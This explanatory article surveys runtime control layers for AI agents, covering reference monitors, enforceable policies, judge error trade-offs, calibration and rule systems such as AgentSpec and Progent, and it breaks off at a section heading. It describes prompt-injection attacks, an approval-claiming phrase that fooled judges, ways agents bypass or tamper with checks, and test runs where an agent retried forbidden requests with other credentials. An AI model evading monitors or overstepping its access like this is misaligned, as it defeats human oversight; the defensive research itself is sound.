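# Runtime control layers for AI systems and how to verify their reliability

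## What is a runtime control layer?

A runtime control layer is a component outside an AI model that observes the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model runs and can intervene in them. It may block an action, change it, or pass it to a person for a decision. Some layers are lists of rules in ordinary code. Others are monitors built on temporal logic (a notation for describing the order of events), simple backup controllers that take over from complicated ones, or second AI models that classify what the first one produces. The idea is much older than language models, and many of its terms come from 1970s operating-system security.

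### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own has no effect on the world. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. It can send an email only by producing text that another program treats as a request to send one. Such a request, known as a tool call, names a tool, such as an email service, and supplies arguments, such as the recipient and the body. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by making tool calls, reading the results and making more calls.

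The harness is the software that carries out these requests. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires four elements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what enters the model's input; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. On that definition, part of the control layer usually sits inside the harness, so it can be outside the model but still part of the product that a customer buys.

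Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses an example small enough to keep in mind. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money, under three policies:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day, where a trusted clock supplies the date.
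- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

A policy in this sense is a rule about a sequence of actions. For example, whether a $300 transfer is acceptable depends on how much the assistant has already sent that day. Some policies are also harder to check than others. Ordinary code can add up transfers, but any checker will sometimes misjudge whether a message contains personal data.

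An assistant like this normally also reads email, which strangers can send. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect it from its user's task. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice asking for payment to a different account. Microsoft's documentation for its content filter calls these "indirect attacks" and describes third parties placing malicious instructions inside documents that the model can access. Li and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file all reach the model as one input, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

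### Where a layer can sit

A runtime control usually applies to what the model reads, what it writes, each action it proposes, or the environment in which actions run.

Microsoft's filter runs both the prompt and the model's reply through classification models trained to detect harmful content, with optional classifiers that detect attacks. In the example, an input classifier might flag the doctored invoice, and an output classifier might flag a bank statement pasted into a draft. Neither would catch a breach of the daily cap, because the text of a transfer request does not contain the day's running total.

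A check on proposed actions can keep a running total, such as the amount an agent has spent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out the state that would result, and tests that state against the policy. If the state is acceptable, the call runs and the new state becomes the current one. If not, the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. Suppose the policy caps total payments at $1,000 and the agent has already sent $800 to a supplier. A call to send another $300 would bring the total to $1,100, so the monitor blocks it and the recorded total stays at $800. A later call to send $150 would bring the total to $950, so the monitor allows it.

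But a single tool call may start a program that opens dozens of files and network connections, and a check on the call can examine only the command. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software engineering agents, intercepts system calls before the operating system executes them. System calls are the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* also routes network traffic through a proxy so that it can check that traffic in the same way. It uses a fixed profile to decide routine cases and a language model to decide the rest. This lets it block a malicious part of a program while the harmless parts run.

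A control layer placed lower in the system has less information about what an action means. At the level of system calls, a payment of $30 and one of $30,000 may both look like an encrypted connection to the bank. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of boundary determines what a layer can observe and prevent. This is a reason to place controls at several boundaries at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes making each decision once, with the full context, and then enforcing it through a company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data.

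Restrictions on the environment also include simply not giving the agent a capability. A sandbox confines the agent's programs to an isolated part of a machine, and permissions limit which accounts it can touch. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) warns that live filtering usually cannot make an agent safe if it is poorly scoped and has broad tool access. If the assistant can pay only from an account holding $2,000, it can't spend more than that, however badly the checks perform.

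### Reporting, stopping and instructing

A monitor observes behaviour and checks whether it breaks a policy. A gate allows, blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect. Many gates contain a monitor, but monitors are often used on their own.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, small checks that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call can stop it. A hook that runs afterwards can still warn the model, but the tool has already run. The difference may be small for a file edit, which someone can undo, but it matters a great deal for an email containing a customer's bank details, which can't be unsent. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) makes the same distinction between systems that intervene during execution and the logging tools many companies use, which collect records for later analysis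 without changing the outcome of the current run.

Tallam lists six ways a gate can respond besides allow and deny: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, and roll back an effect. Rollback only helps when the effect is reversible.

Training changes what a model tends to propose, whereas a control layer limits which proposals take effect. Writing "never send personal data to strangers" in the model's instructions also only influences its proposals, because nothing enforces the rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that, without enforcement, agents broke requirements that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of task executions, depending on the test set and the model. These rates may well have fallen, since the weaker model did worse and newer models have overtaken those tested, which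 included GPT-4o and GPT-5. But a model that breaks rules less often can still break them, and an attacker can use prompt injection to target the cases where it does.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for a mechanism of this kind comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that one of these users was malicious and could run his own programs. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Elsewhere in the study, Anderson adds that nobody must be able to circumvent it. Later writers often count this as a fourth requirement,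 "non-bypassable", and call the third "evaluable".

Anderson also showed how a real system fails these requirements. On one Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system was too large to serve as the reference monitor itself, because nobody could completely analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

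A control layer is non-bypassable if an AI agent cannot achieve the same effect by a route the layer doesn't check. If the layer checks the assistant's payment tool, but the assistant can also open a web browser and log in to the bank, it can exceed the cap. This weakness is common. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, checks sat in individual tools, so one tool could complete an action that another had blocked. Developers can measure coverage by counting the paths that the layer checks. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for tool calls inside an operating system, first claimed complete coverage of 123 paths. A later version withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths from agent to system, of which the gateway covered 43.

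The requirement that a layer always be invoked is separate, because a layer can be on the right path and still not run. For example, Claude Code's hooks can include a filter that starts a check only for certain commands. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and advises users to rely on Claude Code's permission system for a hard allow or deny.

A control layer isn't tamper-proof if the agent can write to its controls. Suppose the approved list in the example is the assistant's address book, and the assistant can add contacts. An injected instruction can then get past the list by first telling the assistant to add a contact. The list, the cap and the record of revocation must be stored where none of the assistant's tools can change them. Rules in the prompt can't meet this requirement because they are in the same model input as the text they are supposed to govern. Li and colleagues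 conclude that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's criteria.

The requirement that a control layer be evaluable is the hardest to meet when AI is involved. If a rule adds up transfers and compares the total with $1,000, a programmer can test it at every boundary and even prove it correct. Nobody can do that for a neural network that looks for personal data. When Li and colleagues graded defences, they gave only partial credit on this point to any monitor whose correctness depends on a model. They consider it necessary to place a check outside the model, but not sufficient to make the check correct.

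### When the layer itself breaks

A check can crash, time out or lose its network connection. When this happens, the layer fails closed if it stops all actions and fails open if it lets them through.

Li and colleagues tested two model-based monitors that approve or refuse actions, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave each monitor five kinds of broken reply, including an empty message, a dropped connection and a silence of 100 seconds. Both monitors failed closed on all five, meaning they blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

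According to Anthropic, hooks in Claude Code fail open on most events, meaning the action still goes ahead if the hook crashes, times out or has a typo in its file path. Users can make many hooks block the action instead by changing one setting to "block". The same product therefore contains some components that allow actions when they fail and others that block them, so anyone who relies on it has to check how each one fails.

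Failing closed is probably the right choice for the email assistant, since the result is a late payment. In a machine that moves, however, stopping everything can itself be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a control framework for robots, defaults to failing closed but concedes that this may cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that rejects ordinary actions when something is wrong but allows a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for help, to be authorised in advance.

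### Two ways to be wrong

A working layer still makes mistakes, in two directions. The miss rate is the share of policy-breaking actions that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 actions in a month, with these invented results:

| | Layer allows | Layer blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action breaks a policy | 10 | 90 | 100 |
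| Action is acceptable | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |

The layer missed 10 of 100 violations, a miss rate of 10%, and blocked 198 of 9,900 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of 2%. Because violations are rare, even this low false-block rate means that about two in three blocks are mistakes (198 of 288). Overall accuracy is misleading here because the layer is right 97.9% of the time, while a layer that allowed everything would be right 99% of the time while catching no violations.

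Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero. A control layer that blocks every action has a miss rate of 0%, but the assistant can't do anything. A buyer therefore learns little from a miss rate without a false-block rate or some measure of how much work still gets done. Averages can also mislead. The robot framework in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 38.7% of violations overall but 75.2% of those involving a person nearby, arguably the kind that matters most.

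### What a reliability claim has to cover

Ordinary errors come first: both rates, measured on the kind of work the system really does, for each policy separately.

The 10% in the table applies to everyday mistakes, not to deliberate attacks. Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would get past such a layer at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. Attackers do learn, and Ray shows that an error bound calibrated on benign data does not carry over to inputs altered to fool the judge. Testing a layer by attacking it can reveal flaws, but a failed attack gives no basis for calling the layer secure. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" of his day, groups that tried to break into systems on behalf of their owners.

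A claim also has to cover recovery, since some violations will get through and the layer will sometimes stop working. A developer can restore a deleted file from a copy, but no one can unsend an email, and a transfer may or may not be reversible. The claim has to specify which effects the operator can reverse, how long that takes, and what the assistant may do in the meantime.

The remaining part is logging. The daily cap works only if the record of earlier transfers is right, and every error rate depends on a record of what the agent proposed and how the layer responded. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent can often rewrite the transcript that serves as its log. They call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent.

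## What can such a layer enforce, and what can it only estimate?

A control layer can exactly enforce the email assistant's daily cap on transfers and its ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. It can only estimate whether a message breaks the third policy, on personal data. There are also policies that no layer of this kind can enforce, even one that never misjudges anything. Computer scientists had worked out much of this before language models existed.

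### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule whose violations can always be traced to a definite point in a run. If the assistant exceeds its transfer cap, for example, you can identify the transfer that broke the rule from the record up to that point, and nothing the assistant does later can undo the breach. Formally, every run that violates a safety property begins with a finite "bad prefix", and every continuation of that prefix also violates the property.

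No finite record can establish that a liveness property has been violated, because some continuation of the record would still satisfy the property. An example is "every payment is eventually confirmed." If a payment made on Monday is still unconfirmed on Friday, the confirmation could still come on Saturday.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing afterward can undo it. Such a monitor has a record of past steps but no information about future ones, so it has no reason to stop a run that could still turn out to be acceptable. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent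 the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller act, so the seller can stop working and never provide the service.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by a monitor. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect when the rule is broken, but it would have to stop time to prevent the violation. Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

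Other policies can only be checked by comparing runs. Suppose the assistant must reveal nothing about its user's salary. A reply reveals something if it would have been different had the salary been different, and the record of one run doesn't contain that other reply. Schneider points out that monitors can only approximate such a policy by enforcing a stricter one. For example, a monitor could block every message the assistant tries to send after reading the salary file, including many harmless ones.

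### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that monitors with more options can enforce more policies. Their edit automata can also suppress and insert actions, and by doing both they can hold an action back and release it later.

A monitor must be sound, meaning that whatever finally happens obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run alone if the run already obeys the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any policy simply by stopping everything.

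An edit automaton can enforce the rule about confirmed payments. When the assistant asks to pay, the monitor holds the payment back and lets the assistant carry on. If the assistant later asks to confirm, the monitor releases the payment and then the confirmation. If the assistant never asks to confirm, no payment goes out and the rule holds. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, roughly a rule under which an endless run is acceptable if it keeps returning to an acceptable state. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

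Holding back an action until a confirmation arrives works only if the agent can wait, and agents often can't. An assistant that requests a payment usually needs the result, such as a reference number, before it can choose its next step. And if the confirmation is a receipt from the supplier, it will never arrive while the payment is held back.

### What a gate can enforce when actions are final

Ray examines what a control can still enforce when it must decide immediately and can't undo an action. In Ray's theory, a gate bases each decision on the history of actions that have taken effect, the agent's proposed action, and any scores from models that assess that proposal. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run that would have complied.

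Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's program can tell acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. The theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every yes-or-no question the policy raises, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

If both conditions hold, building the gate is straightforward. It tracks the history and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. In the theory, blocking is always a safe default because a blocked action has no external effect.

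The payment rule shows why the policy has to be a safety property. Suppose someone claims a gate enforces "every payment is eventually confirmed", and the assistant first proposes paying a supplier $300. If the gate blocks the payment, it alters the run of an assistant that would have confirmed it in the next step. That run complied with the policy, so the gate isn't transparent. If the gate allows the payment and the assistant never confirms it, the money has gone and the policy is broken, so the gate isn't sound. The gate can't treat these two assistants differently, because their histories are identical when it has to decide.

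Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because a substitute that amounts to the same payment leaves the gate unsound, and any other substitute alters a compliant run. Ray shows that choosing at random doesn't help either.

An operator can choose a different policy. "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking the second payment. This policy leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, which may be good enough. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is also a safety property, but it is not enforceable because, as Schneider points out, a gate cannot stop time from passing.

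### Checking the rules themselves

Before deployment, an operator may want to check whether each rule can ever block anything, since a rule with a mistake in it may never apply. Ray proves that if the rule language is expressive enough, no program can answer this question in every case. A language is expressive enough if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero. A rule can then imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action exactly when the imitated program finishes. A tool that could analyse every such rule could also predict whether any program will ever finish, which is impossible. This limit applies only to analysing rules in advance; enforcing the same rule while the agent runs still takes one check per action.

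Caps and revocation stay analysable because they use counters in a limited way. The total paid to a recipient only goes up, and the rule compares it only with a fixed number, never with another total. If the cap is $1,000, all totals above $1,000 can be treated as one case, which leaves a finite number of cases. Recipients don't affect one another, so it is enough to analyse one of them. For a daily cap, each combination of recipient and date gets a new counter that starts at zero, so no counter has to be reset. Revocation is simpler still, because it needs only a flag that stays on once it is set.

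For rules of this kind, Ray shows that a program can always determine whether a violation is possible, though it may take a long time. The memory it needs grows moderately with the size of the rules (the complexity class PSPACE). The guarantee doesn't cover a rule such as "never pay supplier A more in total than supplier B", because that rule compares two totals. Ray notes that such comparisons can make the problem as hard as it is in the general case.

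### Policies that need judgement

All of this assumes correct answers to the questions a policy raises. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* uses the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" suits a runtime check because the rule is precise and the vendor's identity is available before the order is sent. The paper assigns "Supplier ranking should remain fair" to design, audit and human review instead. A ban on emailing personal data falls between the two, because the message text is available before it is sent but no precise rule identifies personal data in every form.

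A gate for such a policy relies on what Ray calls a judge, usually an AI model that gives each proposed action a risk score. Suppose a judge rates 100 emails that break the policy and 100 that are acceptable, with these invented results:

| Judge's score | Emails that break the policy | Acceptable emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 25 |
| Low | 10 | 70 |

If the gate blocks only high scores, its miss rate is 40% and its false-block rate is 5%. If it blocks medium scores too, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 30%. Blocking all high scores and a random half of the medium scores gives a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 17.5%.

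No other use of these scores does better. Blocking the high group stops 12 violations for each acceptable email lost, blocking the medium group stops 1.2, and blocking the low group stops only one for every seven acceptable emails lost. Blocking the groups in that order therefore loses the fewest acceptable emails for a given miss rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, which Ray uses to define the best attainable trade-off between the two error rates for a given body of information. A wrapper (extra software around the judge) can't beat that trade-off if it works from the same information, because it can't distinguish a violating email with a medium score from an acceptable one with the same score.

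More information can improve the trade-off. A list of customers' names and addresses might separate many of the medium cases. But the theorem concerns the best possible use of the information, and an actual judge may not use it well. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of proposed tool calls. The two versions in each pair had the same call and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the unauthorised version as riskier, with ties counted as half, so a judge that ignored the source would score 50%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored exactly 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

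Ray also ran 23 judges on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection against agents. The judges rated 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge would rate a random attacker's goal above a random user request (the AUC) ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would score 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. The reference judge, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, scored 81%. None of the judges clearly beat it, though the test was too small to show that they were equal. The judges saw only the instructions, without the surrounding history, which probably made the task harder than it would be in a working system.

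A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls, with a false-block rate of 9%. On the AgentDojo items, it missed 46%, and its false-block rate was 10%. Meta built it to detect harmful content, but an attacker's request may contain none. For example, a request to send money to a particular account looks the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

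### A certificate for the miss rate

An operator can choose a point on the trade-off but can't remove it. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a target, and it works for any judge, good or bad.

Suppose the operator has 99 emails known to break the policy and wants to miss no more than 5% of violations. The judge scores all 99, and the operator sets the gate's threshold at the fifth-lowest score, so the gate blocks any email with that score or higher. If a new violating email is the same sort of email as the 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands below the fifth-lowest score, which covers 5 of the 100 positions. In general, the operator multiplies the target miss rate by one more than the number of examples, rounds down, and uses the score at that rank, counting from the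 lowest.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the violations that occur in use and the calibration examples must be as alike as if they came from the same shuffled pile. Examples written by the developer's staff may well differ from real customers' emails. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may have a gate that misses more than 5% of violations.

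For a run of several steps, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any violation in a 20-step run below 5%, the gate may miss only 0.25% of violations at each step. An operator can avoid this division by calibrating on complete runs, but then the runs must be exchangeable.

With too few examples, the method satisfies the certificate by blocking everything. With 15 violating emails and a 5% target, (15 + 1) × 5% is 0.8, which rounds down to zero. That leaves no score to use as the threshold, so the gate blocks every email. Avoiding this requires at least 19 violating emails at 5%, and at least 399 for the 20-step run.

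This happened in Ray's own experiment, which repeatedly split the AgentDojo items in two, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations is too few to calibrate for that target. At 10%, the gate based on Gemma 2 missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests. At 20%, it missed 14%, but the statistical uncertainty extended to 26%, so it did not securely meet even that target. Results were much better on the 60 tool calls, where a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6% of violations and wrongly blocked 3% of acceptable calls at the 10% target. A certificate is close to useless unless the judge can catch violations without blocking many acceptable requests, and the certificate itself doesn't show whether the judge can do this.

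An attacker deliberately breaks the exchangeability assumption. Ray measured this by adding a fixed 16-token phrase claiming prior approval to the text the judges received, without changing the underlying items. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For Gemma 2, it rose from 23% to 80%. The other three results were inconclusive, and two of those judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer violations with the phrase.

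In principle, the operator can allow for attacks by calibrating to a stricter target. If the target miss rate is 5% and an attack can add at most 2 points, calibrating to 3% restores the guarantee. But this requires a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given size, and Ray lists finding one as an open problem. Testing a single phrase gives only a lower limit on the worst possible damage. The cap and the revocation rule don't have this weakness because they don't use the judge.

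### When blocking changes what comes next

Error rates measured on a fixed set of actions don't reflect how an agent reacts when a gate blocks it. Suppose two assistants behave identically when nothing blocks them, each drafting an email that may contain personal data and then doing something harmless. If a gate blocks the email, the first assistant gives up, while the second drafts another email that may also break the policy. The gate therefore makes more decisions about the second assistant and has more chances to be wrong. But logs collected without a gate are the same for both assistants, and so are the judge's error rates. Ray proves from a case like this that no analysis of such data can always determine how much acceptable work a gate must block to keep a run safe.

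A gate that remembers what it has blocked can also block fewer acceptable proposals under the same safety limit. Ray calculated this for a small invented model in which a blocked agent makes one more attempt. The new proposal always gets the same low score, but it breaks the policy 60% of the time if the first proposal looked risky and 2% of the time if it didn't. If at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, the best gate with full memory blocks 0.55 acceptable proposals per run on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

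To see the effect with a real agent, Ray ran Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, through 949 AgentDojo runs that contained prompt injections. He then repeated them with two different gates:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

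The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly because it blocked most calls, harmful or not. In the office-work tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so its only effect was to cut task completion from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate caused little disruption, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant overall. Gemma 2, the reference judge in the static test, did no better. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

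Ray then reran 389 of the cases and compared each one with and without a gate. With the heavier gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into them, but some may be due to chance. Without a gate, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the original experiment and 38 in the rerun, so results varied even when nothing had changed. The agent was also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might react differently to a block. It is safest to test a gate with the agent it will control, and to compare runs with and without the gate.

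### Long runs

Schneider showed that several monitors on one program together enforce all of their policies. Safeguards for individual tasks are harder to combine into safety over time. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider agents that work through a queue of tasks unattended, with safeguards that reset for each task. They calculate that a defence that is 95% effective on one task has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of failing at least once in 14 tasks.

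The calculation assumes that every task carries the same 5% risk, whatever happened before. Wu and colleagues say this is wrong for a deterministic safeguard, which blocks the same attack every time it recurs. Their measurements don't fit the assumption either. In 485 attacked runs at each length, such a safeguard let attacks through in 2.9% of runs with 5 tasks, 6.2% with 10 and 6.2% with 20. A constant risk that produced 2.9% over 5 tasks would produce about 11% over 20. A longer run does give an attacker more chances, but the calculation can overstate the risk considerably when the attacks repeat.

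Their main theorem, which doesn't require a constant risk, concerns an attack split across several tasks so that each piece looks like ordinary work. If everything the monitor receives over the whole run is statistically the same as in some harmless run, the monitor will raise alarms equally often in both. To catch 90% of such attacks, it would have to raise a false alarm in 90% of those harmless runs. A more capable model doesn't help, for the same reason that no wrapper can improve on the trade-off described above.

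This assumption is hard to meet because the monitor's input includes anything the agent recalls from earlier tasks, so the pieces may be visible there when they come together. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their test attacks meet it. In practice, a layer should keep evidence from one task to the next, such as which requests it has rejected and where each instruction came from.

How long the layer keeps that evidence also matters. Wu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks a sensitive task while a running risk score is at least 0.5. The score was 0.8 after a suspicious event, then lost 30% of its value with each uneventful task. After one such task it was 0.56, and the gate blocked every attack. After two it was 0.39, and 97% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when the score never decayed, but a single suspicious event can then shut an agent down for good. In a test where the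 attacker wanted only to cause such a shutdown, the share of runs that finished all their legitimate work fell to zero. A score that never decays therefore needs an authorised way to clear it, which their system, *LoopHarness*, does not have.

*LoopHarness* keeps several such records, and in 1,000 attacked runs it reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 0.1%. That comparison flatters it, because the attacks violated exactly the rules that its components check, and the evidence for most of them lay in records that the simpler defences didn't keep. More informative is a limit that Wu and colleagues prove on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions in a run of any length:

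B + m − 1 + m/δ

Here B is the number of suspicious actions after which the system halts, and m is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one round of work. δ is the lowest chance that an AI checker detects a round with an unauthorised action that the written rules accepted. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that the written rules can recognise, and it holds however badly the checker performs. The term m/δ holds only if the checker has some minimum success rate against every possible attack. Wu and colleagues tried 18 attack variants, and the system mitigated at least 51% of attempts in each, or at least 39% when the checker was the same model as the agent. They acknowledge that a finite set of attacks can't establish a minimum for all possible attacks.

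## How do written rules check an agent's actions?

A written rule, such as "never use the old payments service", can be in a file that the agent reads, where it is only advice, or in a program that checks each request against a list.

### Rules as advice and rules as code

Many coding agents read an instruction file from the project folder, often named AGENTS.md. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether such a file works as a control. He wrote 278 words of rules on matters such as passwords and handling money, and gave them to Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which ran on a DeepSeek model. For comparison, the agents also worked with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the products' own permission prompts so they would not affect the results.

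All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations:

- A service refused the agent's request, but the project documented an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's credential had expired or was the wrong one, but a more powerful one lay in a nearby file, alongside instructions for a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its access token to another address.
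- A file recommended installing an invented software package.

For these tests, Dhuri added a rule to the rules file that prohibited the relevant shortcut. Every test except the package test involved requests to a mock online service, and he put a gate in front of that service. The gate contained only a fixed table of forbidden requests, with no AI model.

With the gate in place, agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without a file and two with the rules file. The gate blocked every attempt. OpenCode made all of these attempts, and in one run it sent seven requests, varying the method and the credentials. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those seven.

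Dhuri had planned to run the agents without the gate in the other two conditions as well, but an error in his script left it on. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file prevents violations, and the difference between three attempts and two is too small to support a conclusion. The file may have had some effect, though. In all five of its runs without the file, OpenCode used a powerful credential it had found. With the file, it tried to in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

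Ordinary programming tasks gave the clearest evidence that the file was only advice. One rule required an identifier on any request that might be repeated, so that the request would not take effect twice. Another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. These rules conflicted on some tasks. Codex CLI followed the first, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A gate applies the same table whichever agent sends the request, but the table covers only the boundaries that someone has listed in advance.

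### Checking one call at a time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed AgentSpec, a rule language for agents that splits each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user.

Suppose the agent proposes to send $100 to Bob. AgentSpec intercepts the proposal before the transfer runs and finds the rule for transfers. A short function then checks whether Bob is a verified family member. If he is, the transfer goes ahead. If he isn't, the agent pauses until the user approves or refuses. A rule can also stop the task, run a different action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option is weaker because it leaves the decision to a model.

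Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a coding agent and gave it 750 risky instructions. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two of the 25 risk categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

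The rules stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous tasks. Without them, it had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a coding task took 25 seconds on average. But the researchers based the coding agent's rules on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the coding agent's result is weak evidence about risks that nobody has described.

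AgentSpec lets an action through if no rule covers it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks the action and returns a message so that the agent can try something else. For each tool call, it checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls and then those that allow them.

Blocking by default requires a policy that fits the task. Nobody can write one by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's chat account, so the assistant now needs permission to read emails and post messages. But one of those emails might contain an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request for more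 permissions and the malicious one both arrive as text returned by a tool.

Progent requires approval only for policy changes that widen an agent's permissions. Whenever the model proposes a new policy, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the solver finds one, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. An attacker who fools the model still can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

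On AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. For these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well the model drafted policies, and the solver's check contributed nothing. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

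Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. If the user asks the assistant to buy a kettle, an attacker can still use a web page to get it to pick the attacker's kettle.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

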